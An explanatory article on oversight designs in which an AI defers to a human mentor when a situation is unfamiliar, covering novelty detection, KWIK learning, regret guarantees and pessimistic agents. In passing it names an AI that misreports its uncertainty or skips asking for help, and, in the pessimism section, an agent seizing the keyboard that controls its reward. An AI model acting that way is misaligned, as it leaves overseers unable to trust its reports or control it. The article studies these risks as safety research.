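# AI that asks humans for help in unfamiliar situations, and whether this can last for centuries

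## How an AI that asks for help in unfamiliar situations is built

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples or practice, and they work best in situations that resemble their training. Researchers call a difference between the training situations and those an AI meets in use *distribution shift*. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different source or kind than the training data. Harm from distribution shift is already common. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a UC Berkeley research agenda by Benjamin Plaut, cites neural networks that learned to find pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. It also cites a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

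One proposal for keeping AI safe is to have it notice when a situation lies outside its experience, and then act cautiously or ask a human. Researchers have worked on versions of this for classifiers, game-playing agents and idealised mathematical learners, mostly over short time horizons. The problem would be harder for an AI that stayed in service for centuries, because much of what it encountered would not have existed when its makers trained it.

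### One decision, step by step

The design has three parts. A *novelty detector* scores how unfamiliar each situation is. The *threshold* is the score above which the AI stops acting on its own judgment. The *response* is what the AI does above that score, usually *deferral*, which means handing the decision to a *mentor* or asking the mentor for guidance. The mentor is usually a human and sometimes a trusted AI policy. If s(x) is the novelty score of situation x and τ is the threshold, the AI acts when s(x) ≤ τ and defers when s(x) > τ. A complete design also needs a *fallback*, such as stopping, for when the AI has not received an answer.

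Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on the surface. Suppose every surface in training scored below 0.2 for unfamiliarity, the designers set the threshold for asking for help at 0.5, and the detector gives the surface with the vase 0.8. The robot cancels its planned arm movement, which would have swept the vase to the floor. It holds the arm still and asks the mentor what to do, and the mentor tells it to put the vase on the shelf. If the design includes learning from answers, the robot stores the case and the next vase gets a lower score. After a few more, the robot clears vases away without asking.

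If the detector had returned 0.3, the system would not have asked for help and the arm would have broken the vase. The same would have happened with a threshold of 0.9, even if the detector had worked perfectly.

Plaut and collaborators built an agent that can ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. Other researchers had already shown that when the coin is moved to a random place, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping gaps and dodging enemies with skill. Plaut's group gave the agent the option of handing control to a mentor for the rest of the level. One of their detectors uses the probabilities that the agent assigns to its possible moves, and calls the mentor when the largest of them falls below a threshold.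 This measures the agent's uncertainty, not how much the situation differs from its training, but Plaut regards uncertainty as a useful substitute where nobody can measure that difference directly, for instance because most developers of language models do not publish their training data. The threshold has to be chosen by a person, and by varying it the group could make the agent ask rarely or nearly always and compare its average score at each setting.

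### Why the training data cannot settle the matter of the vase

Suppose three scoring rules for the robot all reward coffee, but one subtracts a point for a broken vase, one adds a point and one ignores it. The three rules give identical scores on every surface in the training data, because none of those surfaces had a vase on it. Even a robot that has learned its training data perfectly therefore has no evidence for one rule over another, and a million more clear surfaces would add none. In CoinRun, the rules "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" likewise gave identical scores in training.

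The vase example is a little dated. A robot running on a current language model would probably guess that owners want their vases intact, because the model was trained on plenty of text about vases. The vase is better read as a stand-in for things that the training data, including text, doesn't cover or contains conflicting evidence about.

Plaut considers three alternatives to having the AI ask for help and finds each insufficient. The first is to train the AI on every situation, including ones with vases. Broader training helps, but nobody can cover every situation in a general environment, and the world keeps changing, so an agent may eventually meet a situation that wasn't even possible when it was trained. The second is to rely on the AI to always generalise correctly. The vase example shows why this is insufficient, since no method can reliably pick the intended rule from the data alone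 when the data fit several rules. The third is to have people watch the AI constantly, but there are too few people to do this for many systems, and they react too slowly to check each action beforehand. An AI supervisor could keep up, but it might also misgeneralise.

Plaut concludes that distribution shift is inevitable for agents in the real world, and that the agent itself should request supervision when it is uncertain or out-of-distribution. That would let one human supervise many systems. The argument shows that some ambiguity will remain after any training, but it includes no estimate of how much. The amount of ambiguity determines how often the AI must ask.

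Plaut grants that a badly aligned AI would not ask for help, or would misreport its uncertainty. The proposal is meant for use in training, where the aim is an agent that is uncertain about its own objective and so has a reason to seek information about it. It is not meant to catch a hostile system after release. The proposal therefore depends heavily on training, since an agent that finished training certain of the wrong objective would have no such reason. Plaut also leaves some failures out of scope, including faults already present in training and harms that arise when several individually safe agents interact.

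### Where the idea comes from

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalized the idea as the KWIK framework. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. An adversary picks the inputs. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within a small error ε of the truth or output "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct answer, possibly with noise. One inaccurate answer fails the run, and the probability of a failed run must not exceed a small number δ. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also stay under a bound that depends on ε, δ and the set of hypotheses.

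Their illustration is a bar with ten patrons, where a fight breaks out whenever one of them, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who has which role. There are 1,024 possible groups of patrons, and an owner who memorised outcomes might have to see them all. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, and a learner can treat each as a hypothesis. When all ten patrons are in, every hypothesis predicts no fight because the peacemaker must be there, so the learner can answer without having seen that group before. If Ann is there alone on the first night, the 9 hypotheses that make her the instigator predict a fight and the other 81 do not, so the learner outputs "I don't know" and observes what happens. Each time it does this, the outcome rules out at least one hypothesis, so it can say "I don't know" at most 89 times,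 no matter how many nights it has to predict.

This is a strong guarantee, and it holds even if the sequence of groups changes without warning. But forbidding guesses can greatly increase the number of questions the learner has to ask. For one class of simple logical rules on n yes-or-no variables, Li and colleagues note that a learner free to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 variables, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions. The guarantee also assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. If fights in the bar depend on football results, which none of the hypotheses account for, the learner may rule out hypotheses until it is confident in a wrong answer.

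Two research agendas published in 2016 raised the problem for machine learning in general. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory-floor chemicals in an office, or washes the office pets with soap because it has never encountered a pet. They wanted a model that often performs well on a new distribution and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. They also noted that it may be unclear what to ask, that there may be no time to ask, and that the AI needs something safe to do while it waits. The paper also describes a robot that knocks over a vase, but that example illustrates a faulty objective, because the designers rewarded the robot only for moving a box.

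In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues called the problem *inductive ambiguity identification*, a name from an earlier MIRI agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014). They retell a parable about a neural network meant to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would notice it had seen no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them, "querying the user only when necessary". A KWIK learner that held both hypotheses, tank type and brightness, would ask when shown an American tank in sunshine. But efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses. They also assumed that one of the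 hypotheses was correct, which Taylor and colleagues thought too strong an assumption for highly capable systems in the real world.

### Two senses of "new"

Most of the difficulty is in getting the AI to ask only when necessary, because every situation is new in some detail. The light on the coffee table and the angle of the mug are never exactly the same twice. If the robot's detector reacted to all such differences, the robot would ask its mentor for help before every cup. Much depends on how the system represents the world. Amodei and colleagues, writing about the related problem of measuring an AI's impact, note that the representation could determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

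Novelty matters for safety only if it could change the right decision. An unfamiliar vase could do so, while a yellow tablecloth presumably could not. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that is learning the cost of roads. Three numbers describe each road, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent has learned that the road [1,1,1] costs 3 and the road [1,0,0] costs 1. It has never travelled the road [0,1,1], but it doesn't need to ask about it, because subtracting the second known road from the first gives a cost of 2. The road [0,0,1] is also new, but no combination of the known roads yields its cost, so the agent has to admit that it doesn't know.

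*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines separate measures for how dissimilar a situation is from past experience and how badly the agent acts in it. The dissimilarity measure depends on the task, so two plainly different situations can have zero dissimilarity if the task treats them alike. The other measure, *regret*, is the extra loss from the agent's action compared with the best action. The researchers tested these ideas on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent must keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. As they changed the force of the push, the agent's predictions of the pole's movement grew steadily worse. Yet over a wide range of forces the agent kept the pole up just as well as before, so an alarm triggered by prediction error would have stopped it unnecessarily. The agent failed only when the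 push became too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to throw the pole over at once.

Researchers call this *nuisance novelty*. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) gives the example of a sensor that somebody knocks over. The picture rotates, and the software may keep reporting new kinds of activity even though the people in front of it are doing familiar things.

Boult and colleagues advise care in giving the detector a list of what matters and having it ignore the rest. A novel state of the world may affect a task in unpredictable ways, and nobody can know the risk of an unknown thing until it becomes known. Regret can be calculated only afterwards. A designer who tells the robot to disregard tablecloths is assuming, probably correctly, that no tablecloth will ever hide a hot plate. KWIK partly avoids this problem because its learner asks exactly when the explanations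 that fit the past give different predictions for the present case, but this depends on having a good list of explanations.

### What centuries would add

Plaut says that an agent may "eventually" encounter situations that were impossible at training time. These might be exceptions over a few years but most of what an AI handles over centuries, though that is an extrapolation from the argument and not a finding. Charlie Steiner had said that a trustworthy AI should look at weird out-of-distribution situations and then avoid them. A commenter on his essay *Goodhart: Endgame* replied that "sometimes every option is out-of-distribution", because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. In that case the AI has no familiar option to retreat to. For example, keeping its arm still was safe for the coffee robot only in the kind of kitchen its designers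 had in mind.

The three parts of the design face different problems. The number of requests may grow. The bar's limit of 89 questions holds for a closed list of ten patrons, and an eleventh patron raises the number of hypotheses from 90 to 110. If strangers keep arriving, there is no final limit (this again extends the example, which has a fixed clientele). Thresholds may drift, either because the people who chose 0.5 retire and successors who find the questions tiresome change it, or because further learning alters what a score of 0.5 means. Finally, a rule such as "ask if the chance of serious harm exceeds one in a thousand" requires an estimate of that chance, and there may be no sound way to make one for something without precedent.

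The main positions differ on how to make an AI safe in unfamiliar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) observes that trial and error works only where catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, is impossible. It proposes that high-stakes AI have a designated supervisor, and looks for guarantees under which the AI asks less as it gains experience. Others would make the AI pessimistic, so that it treats unprecedented situations as dangerous and leaves them to a mentor. Others hope to reduce the need for questions by having the AI prefer ordinary plans or extend its concepts sensibly to new cases. One example is the conservative concepts on Taylor and colleagues' list of research topics, which exclude highly atypical examples. The most sceptical view is that some novelty involves Knightian uncertainty, where no probability is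 well founded, so a threshold set in terms of probability can't be applied.

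## Asking less as experience accumulates: guarantees based on similarity

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that as an AI gains experience, it can ask its mentor about an ever smaller share of its decisions and still be almost as safe as the mentor, even if a single error could be irreparable. The proof requires that the mentor's answers follow a learnable pattern and that the AI can tell how similar two situations are.

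### Surviving every round

In the model, an agent faces T rounds. In each round it sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either takes an action y or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action's payoff, μ(x, y), is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is therefore the product of the T payoffs. With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about one in 22,000.

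Regret here means the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's. Most learning theory only requires the average regret per round to fall towards zero. A delivery drone that crashed 1,000 times in its first million flights and 10,000 times in its first hundred million would meet that standard, because the share of flights that end in a crash is falling. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total regret to approach zero as T grows.

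The agent never observes its payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Similarly, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets home knows that there was no crash, but not whether the chance of one was 2% or 20%.

### When an old answer is good enough

To get by with few questions, the agent has to reuse answers. The assumption that lets it do so is *local generalization*. Write π(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and let x′ be some other situation. Then

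|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Both payoffs on the left are for acting in the present situation x. One is for the action the mentor would take in x, and the other is for the action the mentor would take in x′. They differ by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′, so an answer given for a similar case is nearly right in x, though it may get worse as the cases get further apart.

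Plaut illustrates this with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks if they are otherwise alike. Suppose L is 0.02 per millimetre and a doctor has told the AI what to do about the 3 mm spot. Doing the same for the 3.1 mm spot lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, the assumption would fail for a description that recorded only size. Plaut replies that a better description would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but the difficulty is then finding such a description, since it must already reflect where the jumps are.

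The agent needs only the distance from the present situation to the nearest relevant one that the mentor has answered, which it uses as a novelty score. It does not need to know L or have the description itself.

### The algorithm

The agent starts with a list of candidate policies, at least one of which matches the mentor's policy exactly or nearly. It gives them all equal weight. In each round:

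1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor no matter how familiar the situation is. It follows the answer and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it draws a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that this candidate proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If this is further away than the threshold, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
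4. If the stored situation is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action without asking.

The weighting scheme is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm. A past case supports the AI's proposed action only if the human took that same action. If the AI proposes sending a patient home, an earlier patient whom the doctor kept in hospital gives the proposal no support, however similar the two cases are.

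The agent asks some questions at random because it gets feedback only when it asks. If it asked only about unfamiliar situations, it could keep making the same small error in familiar ones without finding out. With random questions, candidates that disagree with the mentor lose weight, which limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. The distance check limits the loss from each departure. If the threshold is r, the agent acts alone only when the mentor has chosen the same action in a situation within distance r, so the loss from a mistake is at most L × r. The regret is at most the number of mistakes times L × r.

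### Why similarity is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that no algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions can succeed in every environment that satisfies local generalization. The worst-case regret of any such algorithm tends to 1 as T grows, which means that in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

The proof uses a line of situations from 0 to 1, divided into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines in advance which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action carries a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the risk never jumps between sections, and local generalization holds. But the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

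Suppose there are a million rounds and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The proof's formula then gives about 31,600 sections, the square root of the product of those two numbers. The agent has answers for at most 1,000 of them. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. With L = 1, each wrong guess adds a risk of at most one in 63,000, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 2%.

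The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With a million sections instead, an agent that was wrong in every round would still have about a 78% chance of surviving them all, because local generalization makes errors in very narrow sections almost harmless. The result also holds if the agent knows L and all the future situations in advance, but has no pattern connecting the mentor's answers in different sections.

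### When the mentor's answers have a pattern

The *VC dimension* is one of learning theorists' two standard measures of how much pattern a class of policies has. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Consider rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than c millimetres". These rules can give either answer for one spot, but with two spots, none of them operates on the smaller and leaves the larger alone, so the VC dimension is 1. On the line with sections, every combination of safe actions is possible, so the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

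The *Littlestone dimension* of a class of policies is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The opponent picks each situation after seeing the learner's earlier answers, but must stay consistent with some policy in the class. For the spot rules this number is infinite, because the opponent can always pick a size between the largest known "don't operate" and the smallest known "operate" and declare the learner's answer wrong.

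The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows in advance. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension d, or it has finite VC dimension d and the situations are *σ-smooth*, which means that no set of situations is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution. For two possible actions, the expected regret and the expected number of questions are then at most on the order of

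- regret: (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T
- questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + D^n)

where D is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. (In the Littlestone case, σ plays no part.) The power of T in the regret is negative, so the regret tends to zero. The power of T in the number of questions is just below 1, so the number is sublinear if D stays bounded. With more than two actions, both bounds are multiplied by the number of actions.

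A small case shows the sizes involved. Let the situations lie on a line of length 1, let L be 1, and let the agent have 100 candidate policies, one of which is the mentor's. The steps of the proof then give these figures:

| | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a random question in each round | 10% | 3.2% |
| Threshold distance | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Expected mistakes, at most | 921 | 9,210 |
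| Regret, at most | 0.092 | 0.0092 |
| Expected questions, at most | about 121,000 (12%) | about 34 million (3.4%) |

In the shorter run, about 100,000 of the questions are random. Unfamiliarity accounts for about 20,000, because only 10,000 points more than 0.0001 apart can fit on the line for each of the two actions. Once the mentor has answered those, nearly everything on the line is close to an answered case. This is the strongest reason to think that an AI could learn enough from asking for help to manage on its own. The longer run has ten times as many mistakes, but each does a hundredth as much harm, so the total risk falls. The share of rounds with a question also falls, although the total number of questions rises about 280-fold.

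The figures are much worse when a situation takes more numbers to describe. With ten numbers instead of one, T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) alone comes to about 720,000 questions in a million rounds.

The regret shrinks as the planned length of the run grows, not as the agent spends more time in service. An agent built for a billion rounds uses a stricter threshold from its first day than one built for a million, so its designers need to know roughly how long it will serve. Learning theorists usually avoid this requirement by planning for a short run and restarting with a doubled horizon each time it ends. That seems poorly suited to irreparable errors, because the early, short runs would use loose thresholds and nothing later could undo the risk taken in them. A long first run would keep that risk small, but the risk would not fall to zero as service continued.

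The theorem's conditions are not always necessary. The spot rules have infinite Littlestone dimension, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell give another algorithm that can learn them even if an opponent picks every situation. The opponent's trick still forces mistakes, but they fall ever closer to cases the mentor has answered, where local generalization means they do little harm. A learnable class is not enough without some assumption like local generalization. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid mistakes entirely, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove is impossible in general, even with finite VC dimension and smooth situations.

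### When actions have lasting effects

So far, regret has compared the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, but a bad decision can also lead to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to environments where some states cannot be escaped and nobody resets the agent after an error. The paper came out in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

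Plaut and colleagues' basic example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. Without help, an agent can find out which is which only by trying one. Under some earlier guarantees, an agent that landed in Hell would count as a success, because all actions there are equally good and it makes no further errors. Plaut and colleagues instead measure regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the agent's total reward. Over T rounds, an agent that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

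The algorithm is much the same as before. It follows a learned policy but asks for help at random at a low rate, and whenever no relevant answered case is close enough. The new part is a proof that an agent with a general guarantee against catastrophe will also earn nearly as much as the mentor. The agent never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and the guarantee covers every definition that satisfies local generalization. For the proof, Plaut and colleagues can therefore define catastrophe as drifting into states that the mentor would have been less likely to reach. An agent that avoids this reaches much the same states as the mentor and acts much as the mentor would in them, so it earns nearly the same reward.

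Over T rounds, with n numbers describing the state, the regret and the number of questions are both at most on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from factors for the policy class, the smoothness and the spread of states. When n is 1, this is T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in a million rounds. An agent with a 3% chance of going to Hell in the first round would have about the same regret, so the guarantee is far from absolute at that length. The equivalent chance tends to zero as T grows.

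Two earlier papers, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, both from 2019, also obtained guarantees on reward for agents with outside help. They assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, so the agent may never see the same state twice. But their bounds depend heavily on n, and they call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. This is because the agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover an n-dimensional space with questions. They expect that initial training data could improve the bounds significantly. Plaut also notes that the bounds allow for a worst-case distribution shift, and that a milder shift might produce less regret.

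None of these algorithms is ready for use. In the 2025 conference paper, the agent may have to keep weights for up to (41/ε)^d candidate policies, where ε sets how closely these candidates approximate the policy class. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 10^56 policies. Plaut presents the theorems as conceptual guides for practical designs, and as support for the general principle of following an ordinary learned policy and asking for help when the situation is out-of-distribution.

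### What a long deployment would strain

These theorems allow any value of T, so the mathematics does not rule out a run of several centuries. However, the assumptions may not hold for that long, and assuming they do extrapolates from the published work.

**A fixed mentor policy.** The payoffs may change from round to round, but the mentor must always give the same answer in the same situation. Suppose the mentor tells a household robot to put used batteries in the bin, and thirty years later the law forbids it. The situation is still at distance zero from the one the mentor answered, so the distance check never prompts a question. A random question may reveal the new answer, but by then the old rule carries more weight, and the theorem doesn't cover a mentor who changes policy. The designers could add the date to the description of each situation, so that answers became more distant with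 age. But then D would grow with the length of service, and the bound on questions would exceed the number of rounds.

The mentor also has to be very safe, since the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per decision has a 37% chance of surviving a million decisions and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving ten million. An agent that copied this mentor perfectly would have zero regret but would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within ten million decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

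Later work depends less on mentors but has other restrictions. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the learner corrects an expert's answers instead of just copying them, and its total regret grows roughly with the square root of T. That is a good result when losses are small and recoverable, but a growing total doesn't rule out a single irreparable loss. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain.

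The agent must start with a learnable class of policies that contains the mentor's policy. Over centuries, people would have to make decisions about things that nobody had in mind when they specified the class. If earlier answers don't help with the questions each new technology raises, the mentor's policy keeps gaining sections like those in the impossibility proof, and the agent must keep asking or guess. Assuming smoothness doesn't help, because it excludes any kind of situation that had zero probability under the baseline distribution. The Littlestone case has no such restriction, but fewer classes qualify.

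It is not known whether finite VC dimension is always enough when an opponent can pick every situation. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) partly solves a related problem, in which a learner may decline to answer but errors can be repaired. If the opponent fixes the whole sequence in advance, errors and abstentions over T rounds grow at most on the order of d² × T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, for any class with finite VC dimension d. The general case is still open when the opponent reacts to the learner. An AI in service for centuries would probably face something closer to a reactive opponent, since people would change their behaviour in response to it.

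The algorithms need exact distances between situations, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect novelty detector. If the measured distance is too large, the agent asks for help needlessly, and if it is too small, the agent relies on an answer to a different problem. The second error becomes more likely when a feature missing from the AI's description of situations starts to matter. Suppose an AI describes X-ray spots by size, density and location, and years later a new drug begins to cause harmless spots that look just like dangerous ones. A patient on the drug and a patient with cancer could then be at distance zero, and the AI would have no reason to ask about either. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard novelty detectors compute anything close to a suitable distance.

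## Treating the unprecedented as dangerous: guarantees based on pessimism

The similarity-based algorithm needs a measure of distance between situations and a mentor who always answers the same situation in the same way. A second family of guarantees needs neither, and applies to agents that consider many explanations of the world at once. These agents assume the worst about anything that has never happened, so they avoid it or defer to a mentor.

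*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that it is dangerous for an agent to learn what to avoid by trying everything instead. The result covers agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Unless some course of action brings near-perfect reward forever, every event will eventually either happen or move permanently out of such an agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could no longer destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter therefore leave exploration to a mentor, as the pessimistic designs do.

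### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with an infinite list of world-models. Each world-model specifies what the agent will observe, and what reward it will get, after any sequence of actions. The agent assigns each model a probability and updates it with each new observation. To make a plan, it selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

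Suppose an AI runs a water plant with a valve that nobody has ever opened. It gives 97% probability to a model in which opening the valve raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.9, and 3% to a model in which opening it ruins the plant and the reward drops to 0. An agent that maximised expected reward would open the valve, since 0.97 × 0.9 is about 0.87, which is more than 0.6. Cohen and Hutter's agent would also open it with β = 0.95, because the first model's probability alone exceeds β and the agent ignores the second. With β = 0.98 it has to consider both models. The worst case for opening the valve is then a reward of 0, so the agent leaves it shut.

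Such a cautious agent would learn little by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the water plant, a mentor who would open the valve gains 0.3 under the first model. If the margin is drawn evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers about 15% of the time. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

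Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring tends to zero, though they don't show how quickly either happens. Their main safety theorem applies to any kind of event E that the agent's models are complex enough to recognise. It shows that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E tends to zero as β approaches 1, even if nobody tells the agent what E is or that it is bad.

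The proof constructs a second world-model that makes exactly the same predictions as the true one until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence gathered before E can therefore change the two models' relative probability. If β is high enough to keep the second model among those the agent considers, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true model and c × w is the prior probability of the rival. If c is 1/1,000 and w is 1/2, setting β to 0.999995 keeps the chance of failure to at most 1%. But a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe might start with a probability of 2^(−1000), and then 1 − β would have to be about 10^(−306) for the same guarantee. Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that w is already large when the agent takes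 over.

They also argue informally that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose the agent has two explanations of where its reward comes from: the operators' satisfaction, or the keys pressed on a certain keyboard. If the second is right, taking over the keyboard would earn it a high reward. An ordinary agent might try this to find out which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both leaves the keyboard alone, because under the first explanation the operators would be unhappy and its reward would be low.

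Michael Cohen (2020) wrote in a forum post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it was unclear whether any method that used no knowledge of human values could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

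### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar result with a simpler agent, which maximises ordinary expected reward. Real rewards all lie between 0 and 1, but the designers give the agent models that allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has, according to its models, little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose.

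At each step the agent calculates the value of its best plan. This value is a weighted average of expected future rewards, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. If the value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. Real rewards are never negative, so a value this low means the agent gives some weight to a disaster unlike anything it has experienced.

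The weight can be small. Let p be the probability that the reward will be −L from now on. If this doesn't happen, the value is at most 1, so overall

value ≤ (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

This is −1 or lower whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% probability of lasting disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

In the water plant, the rival model now matches the true one until the valve opens, after which it predicts a reward of −999 forever. Suppose the rival takes eight more bits to describe, which makes it 1/256 as probable as the true model. If these are the only two models, then just after the valve opened the agent would give the rival a probability of 1/257, or 0.39%, which is above 0.2%. The agent can foresee this, so it leaves the valve shut as long as it has a better option. If somebody else opens the valve, the mentor takes over. With ten extra bits, the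 probability would be just under 0.1%, and the agent might open the valve itself.

Mentors also take over at random moments. These takeovers become rarer over time but last longer, and they let the agent learn what the mentors know without exploring by itself. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps at which the agent does worse than its best mentor shrinks toward zero.

### Novelty as the length of a stopping rule

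The agent's caution comes from the models it considers, not from a separate novelty detector. Ebtekar and Cohen use *stopping complexity*, a concept from earlier work by other researchers, to describe the situations that trigger this caution. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one bit at a time, and halts exactly at that moment. "Halt when the valve first opens" is a short program, so the first opening has low stopping complexity and counts as very novel. An uneventful moment several million steps into the run has no such event to identify it, so the program would typically have to contain something like the step number.

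The *stopping probability* of a moment is the chance that a program made of random bits would halt at exactly that moment. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that a mentor acts whenever this probability is at least A/(L + 1), where A is a constant. This holds because every such program can be turned into a rival model in which disaster begins when the program halts. They regard low stopping complexity as a sign of Knightian uncertainty, though it is disputed whether a Bayesian prior can represent such uncertainty.

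This measure largely avoids the problem that every situation is new in some detail, because short rules can single out only a few moments. A program halts only once, so the stopping probabilities along one history can't add up to more than 1. Fewer than (L + 1)/A moments can therefore reach the level that guarantees a mentor, no matter how long the history is. Since A is at least 2, setting L = 999 limits these to fewer than 500 moments.

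The main safety result follows from this. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is another constant, the agent will never trigger E before a mentor has. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one does not get worse as the true world gets more complicated.

### The price of a larger penalty

Ebtekar and Cohen also limit how often the value can fall to −1. The expected number of steps on which this happens is at most

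L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is again the prior probability of the true world. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this comes to about 69 million steps, however long the run. At one decision per second, that would be a little over two years in total.

The guarantee allows the world to change during the run, as long as the true world is among the agent's models. A model can depend on the whole history, so a world in which the law on batteries changes after thirty years is a single model with a slightly longer description. In the example, each additional bit of description adds about 69,000 steps to the limit. For the guarantee to hold over several centuries, some model that the agent considered at the start would have to account for every later change in technology and institutions. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent considers every computable world, which makes this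 assumption much easier to accept than if the agent considered only a short list of worlds.

The limit does not include the random handovers for exploration. With γ = 0.99, these may take up to 25 × T^(2/3) × ln T of the first T steps. For a trillion steps, that is 69 billion, or about 7%. As T grows, this share tends to zero, though the total number of handovers grows without bound.

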